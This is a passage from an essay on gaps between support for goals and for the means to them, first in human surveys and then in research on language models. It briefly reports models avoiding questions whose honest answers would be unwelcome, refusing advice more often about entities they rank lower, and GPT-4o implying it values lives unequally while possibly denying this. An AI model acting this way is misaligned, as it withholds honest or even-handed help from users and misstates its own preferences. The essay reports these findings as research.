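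In one of their studies, students chose between course assignments that differed in difficulty and in how interesting the topic was. The topic mattered more to students choosing for a date two months away, and the difficulty mattered more to those choosing for the following week. An interesting but hard assignment can therefore seem attractive at first and unattractive as the date approaches, even though the student knew from the start that it was hard.

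Climate targets and climate policies differ in the same way. "Net zero by 2050" describes a good result decades away, while a tax on gas bills raises practical questions about next winter. Some people who support the target and oppose the tax may be thinking about why to cut emissions when they judge the target, and about how to do it when they judge the tax. They might be less enthusiastic about a target for next year, and less hostile to a gas tax that began in 2040.

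It isn't obvious which attitude a government should respect. Todd Rogers told Stanford Social Innovation Review that people struggle to make choices they know they should make and wish they made, which favours the distant view. But people who think about a policy from a distance may overlook difficulties, such as how a family in a rented house would replace its boiler, so their later opposition could be both more selfish and better informed.

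### When an outcome is rated and a means is chosen

These experiments show that the same option can rank higher or lower depending on the question format, though none of them measured an ends-means gap directly. This effect is enough to create a gap when a survey asks about the outcome in one format and the means in another. The invented figures below illustrate this. In the first column, people say whether they favour each item on its own, and in the second they choose between it and lower household bills.

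| Item | Favoured on its own | Chosen over lower bills |
|---|---|---|
| Lower emissions | 80% | 50% |
| Carbon tax | 50% | 35% |

A survey that uses the first format for emissions and the second for the tax will show 80% for emissions and 35% for the tax, a gap of 45 points. With the same format for both, the gap is 30 points in the first column and 15 in the second. If the two rows were identical, people would like the tax as much as the outcome, and any gap between them in a mixed-format survey would come entirely from the format.

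Researchers can check for this by asking about both items in both formats, ideally putting each question to different people so that respondents don't try to make their answers match. The same check applies to language models, whose answers also depend on how researchers elicit them. Similarly, a survey that asks about emissions in 2050 and a tax next year should also ask some people about a tax that starts later, and others about emissions in the next few years.

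## Gaps produced by measurement and by adding up answers

A survey can find an ends-means gap even when every respondent is consistent. Mixing question formats can produce one, as the last section explained. A gap can also appear when the survey asks an easy question about the outcome and a hard one about the means, or when it adds up the answers of people who each accept a different means.

### Easy and hard questions

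In 1963 the psychologist Donald Campbell (not the Campbell of the solution aversion studies) argued that people who say one thing and do another often aren't inconsistent, because saying and doing can express the same attitude but take different amounts of effort or courage. Similarly, a high jumper who clears 1.5 metres but fails at 1.8 isn't inconsistent, and only the reverse would need explaining.

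One of Campbell's examples was Ralph Minard's study of coal miners in West Virginia. Minard estimated that 20% of white miners treated black miners as equals both underground and in town, 20% did so in neither place, and 60% did so only underground. Equal treatment was normal underground but broke social rules in town, so it took a stronger commitment there. The 60% were not inconsistent in Campbell's sense, because that would require treating black miners as equals in town but not underground.

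Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig (2010), in *Reviving Campbell's Paradigm for Attitude Research*, turned this argument into a measurement model. They report Campbell's view that gaps between attitudes and behaviour are "empirical chimeras", and describe behaviour as the result of a person's attitude and the cost of the particular act. They use the Rasch model, which is also used to score school tests:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = θ − δ

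Here p is the probability that a person endorses an item, such as a survey question or an action. θ is the strength of the person's attitude and δ is the difficulty of the item. When θ equals δ, p is 0.5.

Suppose a question about the goal of lower emissions has a difficulty of −2 and one about a carbon tax has a difficulty of 1.5. The table shows the chance that people with different attitudes will say yes to each.

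| Attitude (θ) | Yes to the goal (δ = −2) | Yes to the tax (δ = 1.5) | Difference, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
| −3 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.3 |

A person with θ = 1 will almost certainly endorse the goal and probably reject the tax, even though both answers reflect the same attitude. The size of the gap also depends on θ, even though the two difficulties are the same for everyone. So a group with a larger gap than another may just have a weaker attitude. This could explain part of the difference between the gaps that Rajasekar and colleagues measured among white and black Americans.

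### The hotels that turned nobody away

The most famous example of a gap between words and deeds comes from the sociologist Richard LaPiere (1934), who travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. Only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places they visited refused to serve them. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to these places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests, and 118 of the 128 that replied (92%) said no.

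In the Rasch model, θ would be a proprietor's hostility to Chinese guests. Refusing them by letter is easy, but refusing them in person means losing a sale and perhaps causing a scene in front of other customers. The odds of a refusal were 118 to 10 by letter and 1 to 250 in person, a ratio of about 3,000. If every proprietor had the same θ, refusing in person would be about 8 units harder, since ln 3,000 ≈ 8.

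By Campbell's standard, a proprietor was inconsistent only if they turned the couple away and later wrote that Chinese guests were welcome. Only one proprietor turned the couple away, so at most one was inconsistent.

Dockery and Bedeian (1989) say in *Attitudes versus actions* that the study found a gap between the proprietors' true attitudes, meaning their tendency to act in a certain way, and what a questionnaire measures. They say people commonly misread this as a gap between attitudes and behaviour. Campbell, by contrast, holds that the letter and the behaviour at the door both reveal the same attitude.

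Other explanations are more mundane. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, while the staff met two particular people travelling with a white American.

### What difficulty can't explain

Calling a carbon tax a difficult item can be another way of saying that few people support it. With only two questions, a researcher can choose values of δ that reproduce any pair of percentages. The model becomes informative when there is separate evidence about what makes an item difficult. AP-NORC's experiment provides some, because support for the same carbon fee fell as the price rose. But the model can't separate the possible reasons for opposing even a $1 fee, because δ combines them in one number.

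The model also assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. According to *Attitudes and Defaults Save Lives and Protect the Environment Jointly and Compensatorily* (2014), research on environmental attitudes has found that the model holds for about 95% of people in a society. That research mostly concerns acts such as recycling and cycling. The assumption may not hold for policies, because a tax that one party endorses could be easy for that party's supporters to accept and hard for its opponents.

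In Jackman's and Wodtke's studies of racial attitudes, the groups that more often endorsed the principle were hardly more supportive of most policies. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because if difficulty is the same for everyone, a group that supports the principle more should also support the policies more. Suppose 80% of less educated people and 90% of educated people endorse integration, and 20% of the less educated support a policy to achieve it. If each group's members share one attitude, the model predicts that 36% of the educated will support the policy.

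Another objection is that the model is circular. If researchers infer that someone is an environmentalist because she cycles to work, her environmentalism can't then explain why she cycles. Kaiser and Wilson (2019) avoid this in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model* by measuring the attitude with one set of answers and predicting different behaviour. They used 44 opinions and feelings about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, the candidates in the 1984 US presidential election, to measure a single preference for Reagan over Mondale. The chance of correctly identifying how someone later said they had voted was 58% without knowing this preference and 87% with it.

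This answers the charge of circularity, but voting for a candidate you like is an easy test. Kaiser and Wilson also found that a model with two attitudes, one to each candidate, fitted the answers significantly better than a model with one, and the two attitudes correlated at only −0.44. People could also hold separate attitudes to a goal and a policy. Researchers should check that both questions measure the same attitude before they attribute a gap to difficulty.

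### Agreeable, flattering and vague answers

Some people agree with almost any statement, a habit psychologists call *acquiescence*. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one random group of Americans, 60% agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions. In another, 57% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. About one person in six would apparently have agreed with both statements.

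Acquiescence creates a gap when a survey presents the goal as a statement to agree with and the policy as a choice between two sides. Suppose half of the public wants lower emissions, half wants a carbon tax, and one person in six agrees with any statement. About 58% will agree with the statement about emissions, and 50% will choose the tax.

People may also endorse a goal because it sounds good, as some white Southerners apparently did with integration. Stepan Vesely and Christian Klöckner (2020) combined the results of earlier studies in *Social Desirability in Environmental Psychology Research* and found correlations of only about 0.1 between a tendency to give socially desirable answers and the environmental attitudes and behaviour people reported. So this tendency explains little of why some people report greener attitudes and behaviour than others. But if everyone exaggerates by the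 same amount, the correlation will be zero even though measured support for the goal is too high.

A vague goal lets each person imagine a version they like. Someone who says yes to "lower emissions" may have a 5% cut in mind, and can oppose a tax designed to achieve 20% without contradicting themselves. The survey would record a gap between support for the goal and support for the tax, when the disagreement is about how far to cut.

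Even a clear question can be too general to predict a particular choice. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes to contraception and recorded over the next two years whether they used the pill. The more closely a question matched that behaviour, the better the women's answers predicted it.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
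| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using birth control pills in the next two years | 0.57 |

A woman who approves of birth control may use another method or want a child, so the first correlation isn't evidence of hypocrisy. Similarly, "action on climate change" is a poor match for a new tax on gas bills, and "cutting emissions from home heating by 20% by 2035" is closer. But researchers can make the goal too specific. If it is worded as "getting people to use less gas by making it more expensive", it already includes the means and leaves hardly any gap to find.

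### When each person accepts a different means

In the first section's example, everyone wanted lower emissions but a majority opposed each of three policies, because each voter would accept only one.

Each of these voters can pass that section's test of coherence. Suppose each values the emissions cut at 100 and expects any one of the three policies to achieve a fifth of it and impose a burden of 12. Each voter has no objection to one policy and an objection worth 10 to each of the other two. They support the policy they don't object to, because 20 is more than 12, and oppose the others, because the burden and the objection add up to 22. A pollster who asked whether people would accept at least one of the policies would find no gap.

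Adding up answers can make the public look incoherent even when every person's views are coherent. This can happen, for example, when 99 people disagree about both an emissions target and a carbon tax.

| People | Want the target | Think the tax would achieve it | Support the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 33 | Yes | No | No |
| 33 | No | Yes | No |
| Total saying yes | 66 | 66 | 33 |

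Two-thirds want the target, two-thirds think the tax would achieve it, and two-thirds oppose the tax. This is a version of the *discursive dilemma*. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that, under some reasonable conditions, no method of combining people's judgments can always avoid such results.

The British House of Commons reached a similar position on 27 March 2019, when MPs voted on eight options for leaving the European Union or staying in it and rejected all of them (UK Parliament, *What's next for Brexit?*, 2019).

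| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a public vote to confirm any deal | 268 | 295 |
| Customs union with the EU | 264 | 272 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237 | 307 |
| Common Market 2.0 | 188 | 283 |
| Cancel Brexit if the alternative is no deal | 184 | 293 |
| Leave without a deal | 160 | 400 |
| Contingent preferential arrangements | 139 | 422 |
| Membership of EFTA and the European Economic Area | 65 | 377 |

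MPs didn't share a goal, since some wanted a complete break with the EU and others wanted to stay in. The closest they came to one was avoiding an exit without a deal, which they rejected by 400 to 160. But they had also rejected the government's deal twice, and now they rejected every alternative on the list.

MPs could back as many options as they liked, according to The Spectator's *MPs reject every option*. They cast 1,505 votes in favour, and at least 563 MPs took part, so on average they supported fewer than three of the eight options. Some may have opposed an acceptable second choice to improve the chances of their favourite, and the totals don't separate such tactical votes from real objections.

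The result also depended on who voted. The customs union lost by eight votes, and BBC News' *Speaker announces results of eight Brexit indicative votes* reports that the cabinet abstained. Five days later MPs voted on four options, and UK Parliament's *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019) records that none won a majority either. The UK avoided leaving without a deal that spring by getting more time from the EU, and asking for more time wasn't one of the eight options. A majority may therefore reject every means on a list and still accept one that isn't on it.

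### How far people act on what they say

Measurement problems also affect research on the value-action gap. Schwarz (2007) describes how Allan Wicker's 1969 review damaged confidence that attitudes explain behaviour. Wicker found that attitudes rarely explained as much as 10% of the variation in what people did, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3. Stephen Kraus (1995) later combined 88 studies and found an average correlation of 0.38.

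Intentions predict behaviour better than general attitudes do, partly because they are more specific. Paschal Sheeran (2002), in *Intention–Behavior Relations*, combined earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, so intentions explained about 28% of the variation in behaviour. Only about half of the people who intended to act did so, while hardly any of those who didn't intend to act did, so most of the gap came from people failing to carry out their intentions.

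A correlation between intention and behaviour doesn't show that changing someone's intention will change what they do. Webb and Sheeran (2006) tested this by combining 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. This smaller effect on behaviour may help explain why messages in the climate megastudy changed attitudes slightly without increasing donations.

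Some of the environmental gaps are much larger. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* reports a survey in which 37% of participants said they were willing to donate to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did when they had the chance. Byfuglien, van Valkengoed and Innocenti (2025), in *Good intentions, limited action*, found that farmers' intentions to adopt sustainable practices helped predict what they did only when farmers reported the strongest intention the survey allowed. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* therefore criticises researchers who measured intentions but wrote about motivating action.

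The gap is small when acting is easy and happens soon. In Kaiser and Wilson's election data, the candidate people intended to vote for correlated at 0.91 with the one they later said they had voted for. Although the correlation excludes people who meant to vote but stayed at home, it suggests that what people say about a policy predicts how they would vote on it better than it predicts whether they would change their own habits.

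Most of these studies compare different people at one time. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross-section*, argue that such comparisons miss how intentions and behaviour change within one person. For example, a single survey can't detect that someone intends to cycle every Monday but does so only when it is dry.

Grandin, Boon-Falleur and Chevallier (2022), in *The Belief–Action Gap in Environmental Psychology*, conclude that the gap between environmental beliefs and actions is to be expected and isn't a sign of irrationality. They attribute it to measurement problems, poor information about what each action achieves, structural obstacles, and psychological factors, especially social ones. For example, in a study they cite on what people know about energy use, by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2010), Americans underestimated the energy that various activities use or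 save by a factor of about 2.8 on average. A person who wants to save energy but thinks a hot-water tank uses very little will try to save it elsewhere.

This explains many gaps without assuming hypocrisy. But a gap can be predictable and still be a mistake by the person's own standards, as when someone forgets to do what they sincerely planned. The explanation also carries over only partly to policies. Someone who can't give up their car because there is no bus route can still support a new one.

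Weak correlations can also hide real motives. Kaiser and Brüggemann (2025), in *Uncovering the relevance of reasons for behavior*, point out that people do the same thing for different reasons. Some people cycle for exercise, and some environmentalists live too far from work to cycle. Both groups weaken the correlation between environmental concern and cycling, even though that concern may be why other people cycle.

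Researchers disagree about how much attitudes matter when an action takes a lot of money or effort. Andreas Diekmann and Peter Preisendörfer (2003) argued that environmental attitudes affect behaviour mainly when acting takes little of either. Mike Farjam and colleagues (2019) supported this with an online experiment using real money, in which attitudes made a difference only when costs were low. In the Rasch model, by contrast, a stronger attitude can offset greater expense or effort, and it raises the odds of acting by the same factor however much expense or effort the action involves.

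The two views are hard to tell apart using percentages. In the Rasch model, people with θ = 1 are 46 points more likely than people with θ = −1 to do something of difficulty 0 (73% against 27%). At difficulty 5 the difference is less than 2 points, because hardly anyone in either group does it. Attitudes would therefore seem irrelevant to very difficult actions even if the Rasch model were exactly right.

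### A survey that could find a real gap

Most of these errors are avoidable. A survey designed to find out whether people really want an outcome and oppose the means would need to do the following:

- Ask the same people about both, and report how many hold each combination of views.
- Give the outcome an amount and a date, such as a 20% cut in power plant emissions by 2035.
- Use the same response options for the outcome and the means, and balance statements in favour with statements against.
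- State how much each means would achieve and what it would cost a typical household, vary both figures at random, and ask whether people believe them.
- Offer several means, and ask which ones people would accept and whether they would prefer something else.
- Ask whether the outcome would be worth the cost and any other drawbacks of the means.

Several studies described earlier did part of this. Jiang and colleagues held the emissions cut constant across four policies, and Elias and colleagues stated how many transplants each payment system would produce. YouGov reported what supporters of net zero thought of particular taxes but didn't tell respondents what the taxes would achieve.

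To keep people from adjusting one answer to match the other, researchers could ask about the outcome and the means a few weeks apart, or compare the totals with those from separate groups who each answer only one question.

Even in such a survey, a few people will meet the first section's conditions for incoherence by accident, so researchers should ask them the same questions again before counting them as incoherent.

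## Whether language models show such gaps

Researchers can ask a language model the same question hundreds of times, each in a new conversation where it has no record of its earlier answers. This makes some of the checks in the previous section easy to run, because the model can't adjust its answer about a carbon tax to match an earlier one about emissions. But the studies described here mostly compare the values a model states with what it does, which is closer to the human value-action gap. None of them measures a model's support for both an outcome and a policy that would bring it about.

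In these studies, a model "prefers" one outcome to another if it chooses the first more often. This doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

### Turning choices into numbers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 language models and asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also asked each question with the options swapped, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

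They then fitted numbers to each model's choices, so that the model chooses outcomes with higher numbers more often. These numbers are *elicited utilities*. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)]

Φ turns the difference into a probability using the normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

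No set of utilities can fit circular choices, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, and the utilities generally fitted larger models' choices better. Elicited utilities can therefore be used as V in the first section's model. But they come from a single question format, and in people a different format can reverse a ranking.

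### Valuing a state for what it leads to

One test by Mazeika and colleagues bears directly on ends and means. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, the first starting state might have a 70% chance of leading to the good end state and the second a 20% chance. A model that values the starting states only for what they lead to should have utilities that follow

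U(start) = p·U(good end) + (1 − p)·U(bad end)

If the good end has a utility of 100 and the bad end 0, the starting states should have utilities of 70 and 20. A model that gave the second starting state a higher utility than the first would favour the good end but reject the better means to it.

The researchers measured how far each model's utilities were from the best-fitting values of this kind. The misfit fell substantially as models got larger. It stayed high when they replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so the larger models' better fit wasn't just the result of a formula flexible enough to fit anything.

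This is evidence that larger models tend to value means in line with ends, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a model may not be evaluating a starting state by what it leads to. It could give the state a high utility because its training text describes such states approvingly, as with Cushman's stored values, and the resulting utilities would also fit realistic probabilities better than unrealistic ones.

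The other weakness is that the formula leaves out the burden of the means (C) and any objection to the means itself (S). A model that liked lower emissions but disliked fuel taxes because of their cost would fit the formula badly, even if its choices were coherent. The good fit suggests that burdens and objections mattered little in these 20 scenarios, but they are most of what people argue about when they debate carbon taxes and affirmative action.

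Another result in the paper is closer to the principle-implementation gap. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life, but the researchers say it may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. This looks like endorsing equality in principle and departing from it in particular cases. However, the cases were choices between numbers of lives saved, not policies to make people more equal. The ratio also comes from a curve on which each additional life adds less utility than the one before, so it can be large even when the difference in utility is modest.

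### Preferred outcomes that don't improve the work

A model that prefers an outcome might do better work when that would bring the outcome about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested this in June 2026 on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They left out the most advanced models of the time because of cost.

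The researchers first elicited each model's utilities for saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. Many of the preferences were unsurprising, such as elephants over cockroaches, but others were unexpected. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe.

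Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts in each of 8,400 pairs differed only in whether that outcome ranked high or low for that model. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better without seeing the promise.

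The researchers also compared other pairs of prompts, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

| First prompt | Second prompt | First prompt's work judged better | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
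| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference (top row), and even the upper end of the interval is far below the effect of telling the model to try hard. Larger differences in utility didn't help either, nor did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The instruction to try hard did improve their work, so they weren't already doing their best.

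Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices between outcomes shouldn't count as evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. This seems right for the outcomes and tasks they tested, but under the first section's model, even a motivated writer might not respond. Suppose extra effort would raise the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and there is a 5% chance that the sponsor is real. Then Δp is only 0.005, and an outcome worth 100 adds 0.5 to the case for trying harder. The effect of an instruction to try hard doesn't depend on whether the writer believes the sponsor is real.

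The harmful outcomes count somewhat against this explanation, because the promise of them was equally doubtful and they still made the writing worse. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, so the harmful wording alone may have had this effect.

The nearest equivalent in people is the survey in which most of those willing to donate to a conservation charity didn't. The models' behavior isn't an ends-means gap, because nobody asked the models whether they approved of working hard for the outcome. The models ranked policies among other outcomes, but Zhou and Ackerman used the policies only as prizes and didn't compare them with the results they are supposed to achieve.

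### Advice and performance

Preferences do predict some of what models do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (February 2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested five unnamed leading models from two companies. They measured each model's preferences among 72 entities, then asked it in separate conversations which of two entities a user should donate to.

Nobody had instructed the models to act on their preferences, but the rankings implied by this advice correlated with those preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked lower.

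The models' preferences were only weakly and inconsistently linked to their performance in these tests. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages after reading that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the entity higher, one was less accurate, and two showed no significant difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On harder tasks that required tools such as web search, Slama and colleagues found no effect, though they had too little data to detect a small one.

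Research on human attitudes would predict this contrast between advice and performance. Davidson and Jaccard's questions about contraception predicted behaviour best when they closely matched it, and "which of these do you prefer?" is almost the same question as "which of these should I donate to?" The donation prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to draw on its preferences.

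Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful makes them answer as well as they can, regardless of who benefits. If so, most users would welcome this value-action gap, which is the same as that of an accountant who dislikes a client but still gets the sums right.

### Making the choice count

People often answer differently when their choice has real consequences for them, but most tests of models ask only about hypothetical choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues made 20 models perform the tasks they chose. For example, a model could choose between a shorter and a longer list, and then had to alphabetise the one it chose.

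The models were more likely to choose the short version of a tedious task than of a creative one, such as writing metaphors. This difference was greater in more capable models. When choosing which questions to answer, the models tended to pick those where an answer could be very helpful, but avoided those where the person asking would not welcome an honest answer. They avoided such questions even when the researchers held constant how helpful an answer could be.

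This resembles a person who wants to help friends but dislikes telling them hard truths. In the first section's terms, helping is the outcome, and the unwelcome answer is a means with its own burden or objection. But a model that picks a different question isn't opposing honesty. Wang and colleagues also used language models to label the questions, and the models' labels often disagreed.

### Stated values and chosen actions

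Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, compared the values that models endorse with the actions they select in multiple-choice questions. They tested seven models on 56 values, such as honesty and wealth, in 132 settings that each combined a country with a topic like work or religion. The models first stated whether they agreed with each value in each setting, then chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it.

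Shen and colleagues call the gaps they found "alarming". They measured agreement between the two tasks with an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match, and got scores from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But this version of the score counts a match only when a model rejects a value in both tasks, and the models accepted values about 70% to 80% of the time. The gaps look much less alarming when measured by the share of mismatched answers.

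| Model | Agreed with the value, chose the action against it | Disagreed with the value, chose the action expressing it | Mismatches out of 7,392 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 802 | 284 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 497 | 695 | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 789 | 413 | 16% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19% |

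For comparison, a model that rejected a random quarter of the values in each task would produce mismatches 37.5% of the time.

Campbell's explanation of human value-action gaps, that acting is harder than talking, doesn't apply to this test, because choosing an action from a list is no harder for a model than agreeing with a statement. Three of the seven models also rejected a value and then chose the action expressing it more often than they did the reverse.

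Some of the mismatches may come from how the actions were written. In a setting about work in India, one action meant to express a desire for social power began "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively". Someone could reject social power as a value and still think this is what a manager does.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, January 2026) reports a similar test of 47 Americans and ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Both groups completed a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and achievement, and then chose between actions in everyday dilemmas taken from Reddit. Each action represented a different value.

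The values in the questionnaire correlated with the values in the choices at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. At face value, the models and the people show a similar mismatch, though each correlation compares only ten values, so the difference between the two is too small to draw much from.

However, the average choices of the models and the people correlated at 0.99. Both may apply the same values in practice, or some of the actions may simply have been better advice. For example, even ambitious people would rarely choose to seek power to settle an argument with a sister, because it rarely works. The low correlations might then reflect what works in the dilemmas more than any failure to act on values. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 to write the actions and checked that experts could tell which value each one represented, but this doesn't make the actions equally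 sensible.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) is the study closest to the climate polls because it includes the environment. It reports that every model tested put a high weight on environmental outcomes in one-off decisions designed to measure preferences, but that the weights inferred from the models' choices in strategic games were substantially lower. People likewise show more concern for the climate when a question mentions nothing else they care about.

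In a game, though, the best choice may also depend on what the other player will do, as it did for the voters in Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment. A model that predicted its partner would pollute could make choices that look like indifference to the environment. As in most of these studies, the games measured the models' choices, not their support for environmental policies.

### How much depends on the question

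The size of a model's gap can depend heavily on whether the model is allowed to give a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap* (January 2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They first forced the models to pick a side in both tasks. Then they allowed answers such as "Depends", which they left out when calculating the rankings.

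Allowing neutral answers only in the abstract task generally made the two rankings more alike. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between them rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Without a neutral option, a model has to rank two values even when it has no consistent preference, and these near-random answers obscure the preferences that do predict its choices.

When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many of them. Many answered "Depends" so often that few choices remained to compare, so the drop doesn't mean that they acted against their values.

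Pollsters have the same problem with people who take no side on a policy, because forcing them to choose could change the size of the gap.

The format also affects whether more capable models have smaller gaps. When models could answer neutrally only in the abstract task, the more capable ones had more closely matching rankings. Mahajan and colleagues found no significant relationship under the other two arrangements. They also found that including a model's own ranking of values in its instructions didn't reliably make its choices match the ranking, and made the match worse for Claude models.

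Irrelevant details can change models' choices, much as they do in human preference reversals. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Models also chose the premium option more often when paying with a gift card instead of from a bank account. A model could therefore respond differently to a goal that sounds pleasant and a policy that sounds practical for reasons unrelated to the content of either.

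Timing may also cause reversals. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different amount up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that can turn support for a policy into opposition as its starting date approaches. But one payment was always immediate and neither option involved a cost, so the experiment doesn't show that a model's view of a policy would reverse.

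### When a model acts against its own information

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applied a test similar to the first section's test of coherence to a model's actions. The paper studied gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, as it moved through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

Researchers estimated a language model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and the value it put on each position from its moves. They then calculated how much value the model lost by not making the best move given its beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it could reason first. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still chose to move into it.

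This comes closer to testing coherence than a poll can, because it separates what the model believes from what it values. But the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four directions. Some of the apparent loss before reasoning may therefore come from poor estimates of the model's values. The grid also doesn't test objections to controversial means, since the model had no reason to object to picking up the key.

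### What a direct test would look like

Researchers could test directly for ends-means gaps by reusing the four power plant policies from the survey by Jiang and colleagues. In separate conversations, they could ask a model whether it supports the cut in emissions and whether it supports each policy, randomly varying the household cost. If the model supported the cut but opposed a policy even at no cost, they could ask it whether the policy would work and whether the policy is unfair.

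Solution aversion would be just as easy to test. Researchers could show a model Campbell and Kay's climate forecast with regulation, green technology, or no remedy, then ask how much warming it expects. A model would show the human pattern if its estimate fell when the remedy was regulation. The version with no remedy would add a baseline that the original experiment lacked.

The main difficulty would be getting models to take a position. Many models in the study by Mahajan and colleagues stayed neutral when allowed to, and they might do the same if asked about a carbon tax. Forcing them to choose could create a gap between two opinions they don't consistently express.

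## How human gaps could pass into a language model, and what experiments show

Finding that a language model endorses lower emissions but opposes a fuel tax doesn't show where this gap came from. The model may have learned both answers from people who hold both views. It could also have learned each answer from different people, none of whom held both views, or its developer could have trained it to stay out of arguments about tax.

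Developers usually train a model in two stages, as Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of psychological testing of models. In *pretraining*, the model processes a huge collection of books, articles and websites and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible token a probability

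P(next token | text so far)

Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The result is a *base model*, which continues text. If the text is a question about a fuel tax, the model's answer is a prediction of what somebody would write next.

*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using a smaller set of examples, ratings or rewards. One form is *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns from instructions paired with good responses.

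### Routes from people to models

Imitation is the simplest way a language model could acquire these gaps. If many writers say they care about the climate and also complain about fuel taxes, a model that predicts their text well will produce both kinds of statement. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human cognitive biases are pervasive in language. This makes them harder to remove than social biases, which developers can reduce by balancing the training data.

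In an apparent case of imitation, *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* found that both people and ChatGPT 3.5 and 4 rated careful deliberation above intuition. The models' average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. The researchers think the models probably learned this preference from their training text. But both models had also gone through post-training, which could have taught it to them.

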